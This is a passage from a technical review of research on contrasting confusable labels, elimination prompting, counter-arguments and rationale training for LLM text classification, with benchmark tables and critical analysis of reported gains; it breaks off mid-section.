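Steigerwald and colleagues conclude that this disagreement limits the macro-F1 any system can reach, and that it especially affects levels 2, 5 and 8, which make up three-eighths of the score. But a system's accuracy could exceed the annotators' 75 percent agreement. The annotators settled their disagreements by discussion, and if they always chose one of their two original labels, their first choices matched the gold label about 88 percent of the time on average. The winning system's accuracy was 70 percent, so there is probably still room for improvement overall.

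There may be much less room for improvement on the confusable pairs, where a counter-argument is supposed to help. Suppose that, of 100 utterances on the border between levels 6 and 7, the text clearly supports one level in 60 and supports both equally in the other 40, so the gold labels for those 40 are effectively random. A model that gets 50 of the clear cases and 20 of the disputed ones right scores 70 percent. Perfect arguments would fix the ten errors on clear cases and raise the score to 80 percent. The other 20 errors would remain, some of them backed by excellent arguments.

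Na and colleagues' annotators saw suggestions from an assistant built on Gemini 2.5, which proposed two ranked levels for each utterance and gave a short rationale for each level. This saved time, but both annotators saw the same suggestions, so they may have agreed more than they would have on their own. The gold labels may also lean toward levels that Gemini can justify convincingly, which could favor a system built on the same model. Two experts rated 45 of the assistant's analyses for evidence, plausibility and insight on a seven-point scale. In 42 percent of cases, they differed by three or more points on at least one criterion.

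PsyCoMark's labels are harder to assess because about 3,500 of its roughly 4,100 comments have only one annotator. Marhoefer and colleagues report that 18.1 percent of the comments are labelled "Can't tell", a label that the official scoring of the conspiracy subtask leaves out. This removes some openly doubtful cases, but not those where a single annotator was sure and another would have disagreed. Such cases may be common, since pairs of annotators in *Conspiracy Frame* (2026) reached an average kappa of only 0.41 when judging whether Telegram messages were conspiratorial.

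## Experiments in comparing two similar labels

A prompting experiment can change only the reasoning and keep the model, examples and candidate labels fixed. *Mitigating Boundary Ambiguity and Inherent Bias for Text Classification* (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2024) reports the main experiment of this kind on confusable labels. The experiment tested a method called PC-CoT on GPT-3.5-Turbo, Qwen-72B and LLaMA2-70B, which much stronger models have since replaced.

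Lu and colleagues first measured how accurately models choose from long lists of labels. GPT-3.5-Turbo chose correctly 94.3 percent of the time between two labels, but only 32.5 percent of the time among 60. Models also did worse when the listed labels were similar than when they were random. Always listing the correct label first changed LLaMA2-70B's accuracy by 35 percent and Qwen-72B's by 39 percent. Comparing labels two at a time should ease all these problems even if the model writes no reasons. Measuring what the reasoning adds therefore requires giving every prompt the same shortlist and comparing its labels in pairs, as Lu and colleagues did.

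### How PC-CoT works

The method first makes a shortlist and then runs a knockout contest among its labels:

1. The model cuts the full list to five labels. With GPT-3.5-Turbo and Qwen-72B, a program groups similar labels into clusters, draws some labels from each cluster, and has the model keep the likeliest of them. It repeats this until five remain.
2. The program takes two labels from the shortlist, with labeled example sentences for each.
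3. The model states what the example sentences have in common.
4. The model sets those similarities aside and states the key difference between the two labels.
5. The model reads the message and picks one of the two labels. The other drops out.
6. The program repeats steps 2 to 5 until one label is left, which takes four comparisons.

This is a form of process of elimination in which every rejection follows a comparison with one named rival.

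In one example from BANKING77, a customer writes, "put my top-up into the card and it hasn't changed". The gold label is pending_top_up, and the rival is top_up_failed. The example sentences are "why isn't my top-up going through?" for pending_top_up and "My top-up didn't go through" for top_up_failed. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote that both sentences mention a top-up that has not gone through, but that the top_up_failed sentence stresses the failure while the pending_top_up sentence expresses uncertainty. It then chose pending_top_up, reasoning that the customer seemed unsure. With four simpler prompts for the same pair, it wrongly chose top_up_failed.

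The label is right, but the reason is poor. The customer reports that nothing has changed and expresses no uncertainty. The word "just" would be a better reason, since recently added money may still be on its way.

PC-CoT is close to a discriminative rationale, but the model argues about the two labels instead of the message. It compares them using other people's sentences, and in the printed prompts the message does not appear until step 5. The model therefore can't slant its comparison toward the label it would choose for that message, although it can still apply the comparison in a biased way. For the same reason, the comparison doesn't describe how the model interpreted the message, so the experiment does not test faithfulness.

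### Gains on three older models

Lu and colleagues used four datasets of short requests, with 54 to 150 labels each. They kept only hard test messages, where a trained classifier gave nearly equal probabilities to its two most likely labels. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the four datasets. With every prompt in the table, the model compares pairs of labels from the same shortlist.

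| Prompt | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Qwen-72B | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples, no reasoning | 52.1 | 48.1 | 48.7 |
| Examples, no reasoning | 56.1 | 54.0 | 57.6 |
| Examples, chain-of-thought | 54.8 | 59.9 | 39.2 |
| PC-CoT | 62.0 | 63.0 | 53.2 |

The third row is the most useful comparison because its prompt comes close to asking for a supporting rationale. Each example in the prompt includes a post-hoc rationale for its gold label, and the model then explains its own choice for the new message. PC-CoT beat this prompt by 7.2 points on GPT-3.5-Turbo, 3.1 on Qwen-72B and 14.0 on LLaMA2-70B.

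The largest of these gains, on LLaMA2-70B, is the least impressive because ordinary chain-of-thought had made that model much worse. PC-CoT recovered only part of the loss and finished 4.3 points below the prompt with examples and no reasoning. Lu and colleagues describe this as a slight shortfall on BANKING77 and CLINC150. In their results, PC-CoT almost tied with that prompt on BANKING77 but fell 8.9 points below it on CLINC150. They do not mention the biggest loss, 10.6 points on HWU64. PC-CoT beat each model's best alternative prompt by about 6 points on GPT-3.5-Turbo and 3 on Qwen-72B. Scores on a single dataset often varied by 2 to 4 points between runs, so the gain on Qwen-72B is not very secure.

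Lu and colleagues also report that PC-CoT improved GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy by 54 percent, from 40.2 to 62.0. The baseline was a prompt with all the labels and no examples. Adding examples raised accuracy to 53.3, and shortlisting and pairing raised it to 56.1, so the written comparison accounts for only about 6 of the 22 points.

On four easier tasks, including two that involved sorting news stories by topic, PC-CoT beat ordinary chain-of-thought by only 0.1 to 1.5 points. This fits the idea that contrasting labels helps mainly when they are easily confused, though easier tasks also leave less room for any method to improve.

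The method also needs a fairly capable model. Qwen-14B averaged 60.1 percent with PC-CoT, against 55.6 for its best alternative. Qwen-1.8B averaged 21.5 percent with PC-CoT, against 33.8 with ordinary chain-of-thought and 28.5 with no examples or reasoning. On CLINC150 the smaller model's score fell from 54.2 to 25.8 percent, though Lu and colleagues call its result slightly worse. They suggest that small models have trouble following the instructions.

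PC-CoT also requires many model calls. Lu and colleagues report an average of 12 per message, and about 26 minutes per 1,000 messages instead of 2. The count may be too low, since four comparisons with three prompts each would use 12 calls, not counting any used for shortlisting. The program could save calls by reusing its label comparisons, which don't depend on the message. The extra calls alone don't seem to explain the gain. Lu and colleagues also tested a version that used 12 calls per message but built its shortlist by repeated voting and compared labels without reasoning, and it beat a single call by only 0.2 points.

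### Differences alone added nothing

To see which steps mattered, Lu and colleagues removed the similarity step, the difference step, or both, using GPT-3.5-Turbo.

| Steps before the decision | BANKING77 | HWU64 | LIU54 | CLINC150 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarities and differences | 61.8 | 65.1 | 37.4 | 83.8 | 62.0 |
| Similarities only | 50.2 | 61.1 | 31.3 | 80.2 | 55.7 |
| Differences only | 51.5 | 52.4 | 30.3 | 75.7 | 52.5 |
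| Neither | 47.3 | 59.0 | 33.4 | 74.7 | 52.6 |

Stating the differences alone was no better than stating neither similarities nor differences. It may have been slightly worse, because the four scores for stating neither, in the last row, average 53.6, a point more than the printed average. Stating the similarities alone gave a small gain, and stating both gave a large one.

Lu and colleagues conclude that a model must set aside the features two labels share before it can find the ones that distinguish them. This makes sense in terms of likelihood ratios, because a feature that is equally likely under both labels isn't evidence for either over the other. A model that has just written "both mention a top-up" is less likely to cite the top-up as a reason to choose one label over the other.

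More mundane explanations are also possible. The difference prompt tells the model to put aside "the mentioned shared characteristics", but without the similarity step none have been mentioned, so the version without that step may have failed partly because its instructions were confusing. The full method also gives the model more text to work from, and Lu and colleagues did not compare it with irrelevant text of the same length.

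Either way, the result is discouraging for the plain template for discriminative rationales, which requires an argument against the rival label but no statement of what the two labels share. The ablation gives a reason to try adding a field for that statement, which would take little effort. But this is only one ablation on one old model, and it concerns comparisons of labels rather than arguments about a message.

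### The shortlist limits accuracy

A comparison cannot rescue a label that is no longer in the contest. Final accuracy is therefore a product:

```
accuracy = share of messages whose gold label is on the shortlist
           × share of those messages that the comparisons get right
```

For GPT-3.5-Turbo with PC-CoT, the figures in percent are as follows. The last column is the second column divided by the first.

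| Dataset | Gold label on shortlist | Finally correct | Correct if on shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| BANKING77 | 77.0 | 61.8 | 80 |
| HWU64 | 91.0 | 65.1 | 72 |
| LIU54 | 55.7 | 37.4 | 67 |
| CLINC150 | 94.4 | 83.8 | 89 |

On BANKING77, the shortlist left out the correct label for about 23 of every 100 messages, so even perfect comparisons could not have raised accuracy above 77.0 percent. The comparisons chose the wrong label for another 15 of every 100. When the shortlist did include the correct label, the contrast chose it 80 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for ordinary chain-of-thought.

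Lu and colleagues also tried a simpler way of shortlisting, in which the model repeatedly picks the most likely labels and sets them aside. For the top-up message, this method left the gold label, pending_top_up, out of its five labels, so no argument could have led to it. But over all the hard BANKING77 messages, the simpler method kept the gold label slightly more often, in 80.1 percent of cases.

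The knockout format itself adds errors, because the gold label has to win every comparison it enters. Suppose it wins each comparison 90 percent of the time, and each winner goes straight into the next one. The gold label then has a 90 percent chance of being the final choice if it enters last, but only a 66 percent chance (0.9⁴) if it enters first, because it must win four comparisons in a row.

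Label errors lower accuracy here too. In LIU54, Lu and colleagues found the message "how we calculate" labeled sendemail. Choosing messages that a classifier was unsure about probably picked up more of these errors than random sampling would have.

A longer shortlist is more likely to include the gold label, but it also gives the model more labels to confuse. Gupta, Giri and Talur (2026), in *From Confusion to Clarity*, measured this trade-off with Qwen3-32B, a 2025 model, on a catalog from the Indian retailer Flipkart with 351 product categories. A search for the ten labels most similar to the product text included the gold label 86 percent of the time. They then added, for each of the ten, the label that the model had most often confused with it on training data. The expanded list averaged 18 labels and included the gold label 98.1 percent of the time, compared with 92.4 percent for a list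 of the 20 most similar labels.

But when the gold label was present, the model missed it 21.9 percent of the time, up from 15.5 percent. Overall accuracy, the product of the two stages' success rates, still rose from about 73 to 77 percent with the longer list. Written rules for telling pairs of labels apart then reduced the misses to 17.1 percent and raised overall accuracy to about 81 percent.

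### Contrasting labels with newer models

The 2026 studies here test an idea related to PC-CoT. They give the model information about confusable labels, usually from its own past errors or from written regulations. None of them repeats PC-CoT itself on newer models. Where a study isolates the effect of contrasting the labels, the gain is about 2 points.

Gupta and colleagues come closest to a controlled test. For each training error, they asked a model which signal in the text pointed to the correct label rather than the predicted one. They merged the answers into one rule for each confused pair. Qwen3-32B then read the relevant rules and chose a label in a single call. As a control, they rewrote the same knowledge as a description of each label's distinguishing features, without naming a rival label. On the most detailed Flipkart categories, macro-F1 was 74.2 with no rules, 74.8 with the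 descriptions and 76.7 with the rules for pairs, so most of the improvement depended on naming the rival.

This supports the central idea of discrimination-forcing, although the model read the contrast instead of writing one. The whole method beat a plain prompt that listed all the labels by 11.2 points on Flipkart, but by only 1.8 on legal clauses and 1.1 on the detailed categories of academic abstracts. RoBERTa, a much smaller model trained on the same labeled data, outscored the method on all three datasets, by 5 to 23 points. With only a tenth of the Flipkart training data, however, RoBERTa scored 31.8 and the method with rules scored 70.2.

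In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested contrasting examples in data annotation. They built seven datasets in which five people labeled every item, and counted a model's label as correct if at least two of the five had chosen it. Their system uses three annotator models and a verifier that compares the models' reasons. When the system mislabels a training item, it retrieves two similar items that it labeled correctly. A model then writes a rule that distinguishes them from the mislabeled item. The system keeps only rules that recur and uses them, with examples, to label similar items.

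The system averaged 74.7 percent, against 70.2 for the best competing method, but both figures depend on much more than contrast, including how each method rewrites its prompts. The ablations on the four text datasets are more informative. The full system scored 71.8 percent on these datasets. It scored 69.5 when it wrote its rules from errors alone, without the similar correct items, and 68.1 with no such rules. Contrast therefore added about 2.3 points. With 4,000 test items, random variation in the choice of items is unlikely to explain the difference, though rewriting prompts can also give different results from one run to the next.

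Removing the contrasting items lowered the score most, by 4 points, on a medical privacy task with only two labels. This is surprising because Eberle and colleagues suggest that evidence for one of two labels is already evidence against the other. Perhaps the contrasting items helped by clarifying the annotation guidelines, which evidence in the text cannot do.

On the most ambiguous items, where no more than two of the five people agreed on any label, Ke and colleagues' system also scored nearly 8 points higher than the same arrangement of models without optimization. A contrast should help most on these items, but the gain again includes the effect of the whole system.

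Regulations often contain exclusions and thresholds that can serve as arguments against rival labels. *Constraint-Aware Hierarchical Search for Regulation-Driven Fine-Grained Classification* (Wang, Tan and Chen, 2026) uses customs codes, which divide goods into ever narrower categories. One example is a hybrid car with a gasoline engine and a battery that charges from a wall outlet. The car's electric motor rules out the code for cars with only a gasoline engine, and its ability to charge from an outlet rules out the code for hybrids that cannot be charged externally.

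The system uses DeepSeek V3.2 and works down the hierarchy of codes, at each step comparing up to eight neighboring categories along with their definitions, notes and exclusions. It correctly classified 58.3 percent of 370 products chosen for their resemblance to neighboring categories. The best competing system, in which several agents search the regulations together, reached 47.9 percent.

Most of that lead came from starting the search at a category found by searching the whole hierarchy, instead of at the top, which raised accuracy from 50.5 to 58.3 percent. Raising the number of candidates from three to eight added 3.7 points. Showing the model all the information about each category, including its exclusions, instead of only its title and relevant excerpts added 2.3 points. The same change added 4.2 points on a set of easier products, although exclusions should matter most for telling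 similar categories apart. One likely reason is that 27 percent of searches on the hard products had already gone wrong by the second level, so the model never saw the right exclusions. On another task, classifying goods under export controls, the system led a simpler search by only 0.6 points, less than the variation between runs.

Two studies of stronger models are less encouraging. *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (Camporese, Massacci and Gong, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude 4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max on 263 comments by students who were looking for security flaws in code. The models decided whether each of nine descriptions, such as "mentions a variable", applied to each comment. Adding definitions raised the average kappa with the human annotators from 0.37 to 0.42, but the rise was not statistically significant after correction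 for multiple tests. Adding other people's annotations brought no clear further gain, and neither did then adding pairs of supposedly similar comments with opposite labels and an explanation of the difference.

This is weak evidence against contrasting examples, because the pairs were poor. In one pair, the first comment names the variables "inv and debug", and the second comes from a student who is not very experienced with C. Few annotators would confuse the two. GPT-4o chose the pairs, so they were not necessarily hard for the four tested models. Some failures also had little to do with similar labels. For example, with one prompt, GPT-5 marked every comment as mentioning a variable or method.

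Similar labels still cause errors in newer models. In *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026), small models from several families became more accurate as the researchers cut the labels from six to two, and removing the vague label "Offensive" helped most. Fewer options make any task easier, so only the large effect of removing "Offensive" suggests that similarity between labels caused errors.

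*From Errors to Rules* (Cui, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gives the best clue about when a contrast helps a capable model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified training texts in batches, identified the pairs of labels it had confused, and rewrote its own prompt with rules for separating them. The rewritten prompt averaged 85.6 percent over eight datasets, the same as a prompt with 20 randomly chosen examples. The rules did better on CLINC150 (94.4 percent against 93.0) and worse on MASSIVE, a set of requests to a voice assistant (87.8 against 90.1). Cui and colleagues found that rules helped when errors were concentrated in a few pairs or shared a pattern, but not when they were spread over many overlapping labels.

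Their clearest success was on TREC, a set of questions sorted by the type of answer they call for. TREC counts companies and other organizations as "human beings", though the label's name doesn't suggest this. After misclassifying one question about a Japanese electronics company, the model wrote a rule that corrected the labels of more than 25 test questions. A model that saw only the question and the label names could have argued carefully against "human beings" and made the wrong label look better supported.

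## Experiments in asking for wrong answers and counter-arguments

PC-CoT makes a model compare two labels before it chooses one. Other researchers have asked models for simpler things, such as a reason why one option is wrong, a wrong answer alongside the right one, or an objection to the text itself. Each request covers part of what a discriminative rationale does, but the results range from clear losses of accuracy to gains of more than 50 points.

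### Rejecting one of two options

When a question has two options and only one is correct, identifying the wrong option also identifies the right one. Balepur, Palta and Rudinger (2024), in *It's Not Easy Being Wrong*, used this fact to test process of elimination, the exam technique of ruling out wrong options. They took 500 questions from each of four datasets on common sense and school science, and cut each question to two options. Seven models were asked to choose the correct option and, separately, the incorrect one. Each prompt included ten worked examples.

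On every dataset, every model was less accurate when asked to choose the incorrect option than the correct one, with or without written reasoning. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the four datasets.

| Model | Correct option, with reasoning | Incorrect option, with reasoning | Incorrect option, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 81 | 52 | 41 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 84 | 53 | 30 |
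| LLaMA-2 70B | 91 | 83 | 77 |
| Falcon 7B | 63 | 46 | 48 |
| Falcon 40B | 84 | 60 | 72 |
| Falcon 180B | 90 | 78 | 87 |
| GPT-3.5 | 92 | 83 | 80 |

The largest models had much smaller gaps than the small LLaMA-2 models, but the gap did not shrink steadily with size. It was wider for Falcon 40B than for Falcon 7B, which was poor at both tasks. LLaMA-2 13B scored well below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so it must often have named the correct option despite its instructions. Written reasons usually improved elimination for the LLaMA-2 models but never for the Falcon models. Falcon 180B fell from 87 to 78 percent when it had to argue against an option before rejecting it.

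Balepur and colleagues also found that, with reasoning, Falcon 180B gave the same answer under the two strategies 78.2 percent of the time on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions. Two runs of choosing the correct option agreed 92.9 percent of the time, but two runs of elimination agreed only 83.1 percent of the time, so comparing against the first figure somewhat overstates the conflict between strategies. Still, the agreement and accuracy figures together imply that the model chose the right option directly on about five in six of the questions where elimination failed, so missing knowledge does not explain most of those failures.

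Balepur and colleagues read a sample of failures from the three largest models and found mostly reasoning errors and "misaligned" rationales, in which the model mostly defended the option it was supposed to reject. One question asked what to call someone who isn't clever, bright or competent, and offered "ineffectual" and "stupid". The model wrote that "stupid" describes such a person, but concluded that "stupid" was the incorrect answer. Other rationales gave false objections to the correct option, such as that sand won't retain much of the Sun's energy because it conducts heat poorly.

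A misaligned rationale can pair a good argument with the wrong verdict. In the template for discriminative rationales, the same error would put an argument for the rival label in the field meant for the argument against it. A reader or a critic step could catch this, but an accuracy score could not reveal it.

With more than two options, errors build up over successive eliminations. LLaMA-2 70B, with reasoning, answered 78.2 percent of five-option CommonsenseQA questions correctly when it chose directly, but only 66.2 percent when it first eliminated three options one at a time. The final choice between two options was easier, and the model got it right 87.3 percent of the time when the correct option remained. But in 24 percent of the questions it had already eliminated the correct option, just as a bad shortlist can leave out the right answer.

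### Elimination in newer models

These seven models are old, and the loss of accuracy is much smaller in later ones. *StateSwap* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked Qwen-2.5-7B and GLM-4-9B, two small models from 2024, for either the correct or the incorrect options on exam questions. Compared with asking for the correct options, asking for the incorrect ones changed accuracy by between −2.8 and +2.3 points, depending on the model and dataset.

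The two requests still led to different answers. Qwen-2.5-7B scored about 65 percent with each request on a subset of MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, but the reported overlap implies that it answered only 56 percent correctly with both. On about 18 percent of the questions, it was right with one request and wrong with the other. Some of this difference may not come from elimination, since rewording a prompt can also change answers. Gao and colleagues then copied part of the model's internal state from one version of the prompt into the other, which raised accuracy by 0.9 to 4.4 points in all eight comparisons. That suggests the model processes the same question differently under the two requests.

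*Check The Scoreboard* (2026) covers 31 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Each model chose an answer and, in response to a separate prompt, listed the options to eliminate as wrong. Within a family, larger models and models that reason before answering were less likely to eliminate the answer they had chosen. These models were more consistent, but the task didn't ask for arguments against the eliminated options. A model can also avoid contradicting itself by eliminating very few options, and Llama 3.1 tended to eliminate few.

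Models do worse when they have to reject every option. *None of the Others* (2025) tested models on questions whose correct answer is always "None of the others". The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-70B lost between 10 and 39 percent of its original accuracy in four settings, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did well on the ordinary questions, lost 53 percent on the English version of MMLU. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) also found this problem in a test that deleted the correct option and told eleven models that they could answer "none". The models still picked one of the remaining options between 12 and 98 percent of the time. A classifier faces the same situation whenever its shortlist omits the gold label, and a prompt that requires a final label from the list doesn't allow "none" as an answer.

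Newer models sometimes eliminate options without being told to. In *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026), models that had to infer a rule from a series of trials shifted toward using each trial to discard hypotheses. But a list of options can also lead a model away from the evidence. According to *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), reasoning models answering questions about what characters believe tended to look for superficial justifications for the listed options, and they did substantially better without the list. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B fell from 55.7 to 51.0 percent when the list was removed. Text classification always comes with a list of labels, so the list can't be removed there.

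None of these tests has a reasoning model argue against one of two options, as Balepur and colleagues' models did, so it is still unclear whether the misaligned rationales have disappeared.

### A correct answer and a wrong one

In *Large Language Models are Contrastive Reasoners*, Yao (2024) added the sentence "Let's give a correct and a wrong answer" to the prompt. The model writes both answers, usually with some explanation, and is then asked in a second call for the correct one. On the arithmetic problems in GSM8K, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 35.9 to 88.8 percent.

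Most of that gain arises because the baseline had to answer before reasoning. In Yao's examples, the baseline output gives the answer first and then explains it, so the explanation is a post-hoc rationale. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy in percent with other prompts on four sets of mathematical problems, of which only AQUA-RAT is multiple-choice.

| Prompt | AQUA-RAT | GSM8K | AddSub | MultiArith |
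|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer first | 41.3 | 35.9 | 92.4 | 96.5 |
| Give a correct answer | 71.7 | 75.9 | 89.4 | 97.0 |
| Give a correct answer and a wrong one | 62.2 | 88.8 | 91.6 | 97.8 |
| Think step by step | 70.1 | 90.9 | 89.6 | 97.7 |
| Think step by step, give both answers | 71.3 | 89.5 | 91.4 | 97.2 |

The fairest comparison is between the last two rows, since both prompts ask for reasoning. Adding the wrong answer changed accuracy only slightly, by between −1.4 and +1.8 points.

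Asking for a wrong answer had a larger effect when the prompt had no instruction to reason, raising accuracy by 12.9 points on GSM8K but lowering it by 9.5 on AQUA-RAT. The GSM8K gain may come from the extra working that the request produces, because the outputs often include calculations and plain step-by-step reasoning did slightly better. Yao suggests that on multiple-choice questions, giving the correct answer already rules out the others. That would explain the lack of a gain on AQUA-RAT, but not the loss. It also fits poorly with CommonsenseQA, whose questions have five options, because asking for a wrong answer raised GPT-4's accuracy there from 82.3 to 83.5 percent.

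GPT-4 did better with the contrastive prompt than with step-by-step reasoning on five of Yao's 12 datasets, equally well on one and worse on six. The biggest gain was 5.2 points, on CommonsenseQA, where step-by-step reasoning had made the model less accurate than answering immediately. The biggest losses were over 60 points, on tasks such as tracking coin flips or joining the last letters of words. Besch and Gerstenberg cite a 2026 journal version by Yao and Yang as evidence that contrasting correct and incorrect answers improves accuracy on reasoning tasks. In the 2024 results, the improvement is mainly over answering without any reasoning.

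Yao also checked 240 of GPT-4's outputs by hand, half from problems it had solved and half from problems it had not. In 112 of the 120 solved problems, the answer GPT-4 presented as wrong was wrong. In 91 of the 120 failures, both answers were wrong, so contrasting them could not have produced the right one. In another 23, GPT-4 had the right answer but presented it as the wrong one.

In one printed example, a road measures 20 inches on a map where a quarter of an inch represents 10 miles. The model began with "Correct Answer: (C) 960 miles", then calculated 800 miles, which is right. It then gave 800 as its wrong answer, arguing that this figure did not account for the scale of the map. Having put the answer first, the model produced a false argument against the result of its own calculation.

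### Counter-arguments to a fallacy

Jeong, Jang and Park (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Better Logical Fallacy Reasoners*, used counter-arguments in a true classification task. Their labels are types of logical fallacy, such as attacking a person instead of the argument (ad hominem). They used five datasets covering 29 types, and one of their examples is "Annie must like Starbucks because all girls like Starbucks", a faulty generalization. The method works as follows:

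1. GPT-3.5 writes a counter-argument to the text, an explanation of it and a statement of its goal. For the Starbucks example, the counter-argument is that tastes vary, so Annie may not like Starbucks.
2. The model turns each of these into a question, which the paper calls a query. One asks how the counter-argument challenges the assumption that all girls like Starbucks.
3. The classifier labels the text once with each query. Its confidence is the log probability of the label it finds most likely.
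4. A final prompt contains the text, all three queries and their ranking by confidence, and the classifier gives its label.

The gains were large but uneven. GPT-4's macro-F1 rose from 0.11 to 0.71 on climate news and from 0.50 to 0.83 on dialogues from the game Argotario, but only from 0.19 to 0.20 on political propaganda. The rise on COVID-19 texts, from 0.25 to 0.76, means little, because the reported accuracies are consistent with a test set of only 14 texts.

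Jeong and colleagues also tested each query alone. These are the macro-F1 scores for GPT-3.5-Turbo:

| Dataset | No query | Counter-argument | Explanation | Goal | All three, ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Argotario | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| LOGIC | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| COVID-19 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
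| Climate | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.58 |

The counter-argument was the weakest of the three queries on four of the five datasets, and on two of those it added nothing. On the fifth, climate news, it beat the goal query, but that gain seems to come more from the question than from the counter-argument, because the model scored only 0.15 when it received the counter-argument itself instead of the question. Removing the ranking also usually made little difference, lowering GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores with all three queries by at most 0.05.

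### Four different requests

The tasks in these experiments differ. For example, a model might have to explain why card_delivery_estimate is the wrong label for the bank message "I ordered my card but it still isn't here" without mentioning card_arrival. The label fits fairly well, since the message is about waiting for a card. It is wrong because card_arrival fits better, which the model isn't supposed to discuss.

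Balepur and colleagues deliberately left the other option out of all their worked examples to prevent rationales that pick the right answer and then dismiss whatever is left. They acknowledge that avoiding the other option is nearly impossible for some questions. For example, it is hard to explain why 2 + 2 × 2 isn't 4 without working out that it is 6. Under this restriction, the model must judge the evidence from only one of the two probabilities in the likelihood ratio. A discriminative rationale lets it use both, so the poor results for elimination are only weak evidence against discriminative rationales.

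Yao's prompt allows a comparison between similar labels but does not require one. For the bank message, the model could give pending_transfer as its wrong answer, which would not help distinguish the labels that are easily confused. In one of Yao's examples, the question is what effect music had on a man who closed his eyes. The model answered "soothing" and gave "coma" as the wrong answer. Ruling out "coma" does not help it choose between "soothing" and "enjoyable", which was also an option.

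The counter-arguments in the fallacy experiment oppose the text's claim, not a label. "Tastes vary" is a good reply to the remark about Annie, but it would be just as true if the label were ad hominem. An argument against the ad hominem label would point out that the text attacks nobody's character. Without this contrast between labels, a counter-argument can even suggest the wrong one. One text was a question about why anyone would lend money to a person who looks unemployed. GPT-4 correctly labeled it ad hominem at first, but switched to faulty generalization after a query about stereotypes. The explanation and goal queries led to the same error.

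Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy (2024), in *Let's Argue Both Sides*, came closer to a discriminative rationale. In one version of their method, the model writes arguments for and against every option, then ranks the options. In another, it states what would have to be true for each option to be correct. Across nine models and nine tasks, at least one version beat step-by-step reasoning in 47 of 81 cases, and the for-and-against version did so in 42. The for-and-against version did best at judging the quality of arguments, a task that suits it unusually well. On CommonsenseQA, it lowered Llama 3 70B's accuracy from 80.3 to 75.3 percent.

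Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy suggest that when a capable model already has enough knowledge to answer, arguing for a wrong option may mislead it. *EVADE* also supports this, since its models gave reasons for nearly every label. The format may also be at fault, because with five options a model writes ten arguments, none of which has to compare the options.

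## Training models on reasons for rejecting alternatives

The experiments so far put contrasts and counter-arguments into prompts. Researchers can also train a model on such text, so that it learns from written reasons as well as from labels. Whether reasons for rejecting a rival label help in training depends partly on whether training on rationales improves classification at all.

### Labels alone are hard to beat

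*Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (Shi, Bian and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 34 Chinese datasets covering 11 kinds of task, such as sorting texts by topic or detecting their stance. Shi and colleagues gave Hunyuan-turbo, a large commercial model from Tencent, each training text with its gold label and had it write a rationale, producing about 250,000 in all. They then trained Qwen1.5 models, an older open family from Alibaba, on labels alone or in one of four ways that added the rationales. The table gives average scores on five tasks.

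| Training | Output when tested | 0.5B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Label only | 24.0 | 62.9 | 78.4 |
| None | Rationale, then label | 24.0 | 64.1 | 80.3 |
| Labels alone | Label only | 73.4 | 88.5 | 91.4 |
| Rationale, then label | Rationale, then label | 61.3 | 80.0 | 87.0 |
| Label, then rationale | Label only | 68.1 | 84.4 | 89.9 |
| Labels and rationales as separate examples | Label only | 70.5 | 87.0 | 91.0 |
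| The same, with equal weight | Label only | 77.0 | 88.8 | 91.8 |

Three of the four ways of adding rationales did worse than labels alone at every size shown, probably because training normally averages a model's error over every token it must produce. If a label takes up 2 tokens and its rationale 98, the label gets only 2 percent of the weight in that average. The last method in the table averages the two errors separately and then adds them, so the label counts as much as the whole rationale. It was the only method that consistently beat labels alone, though by less than half a point at 7B and 32B.

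Writing a rationale before answering made no difference for untrained models at 0.5B, but added 1.2 points at 7B and 1.8 at 32B. After training, it lowered scores at every size. Even with the equal-weight method, models that reasoned first scored 11.5 points lower at 0.5B and 3.7 lower at 32B than the same models answering directly. Shi and colleagues examined 400 cases in which the trained 7B model failed with reasoning and succeeded without it. Most of the errors were misreadings of the text, not faulty logic. They suggest that rationales tend to cover the whole text when a few words would settle the label, which gives the model more chances to misread something. Because the gap shrinks with model size, reasoning might help trained models larger than 32B, but they did not test any.

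Rationales were more useful on tasks the model had not trained on. On stance detection, for example, a 1.8B model trained on other tasks scored 74.3 with rationales and 67.8 without. The 7B model gained between 0.5 and 2.4 points on four such tasks.

Other studies are more favorable to rationales. *Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained on labels and explanations beat models trained on labels alone on all six of its datasets for judging the quality of conversations. But training on random sequences of words in place of the explanations also improved performance, so some of the benefit came from training on extra text, whatever its content.

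In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained four small models to judge whether a picture persuasively conveys a message such as "Make coffee at home". Models trained to write a rationale first scored between 0.4 points below and 3.6 points above models trained on labels alone, and only two of the four differences were statistically significant. Asking the label-only models to reason first lowered their accuracy by 5.5 to 9.4 points. In this task, training on rationales let models give reasons without losing accuracy, whereas the rationale-first models in Shi and colleagues' experiment lost accuracy.

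### Explaining why each wrong option fails

All of these rationales explain a label, and few of them argue against another one. Sharma, Gupta and Sadbhawna (2025), in *See, Think, Learn*, trained models on explanations of why wrong answers are wrong, which they call negative rationales. They used vision-language models, which take images as well as text, and multiple-choice questions about pictures. The method, also called See-Think-Learn, works like this:

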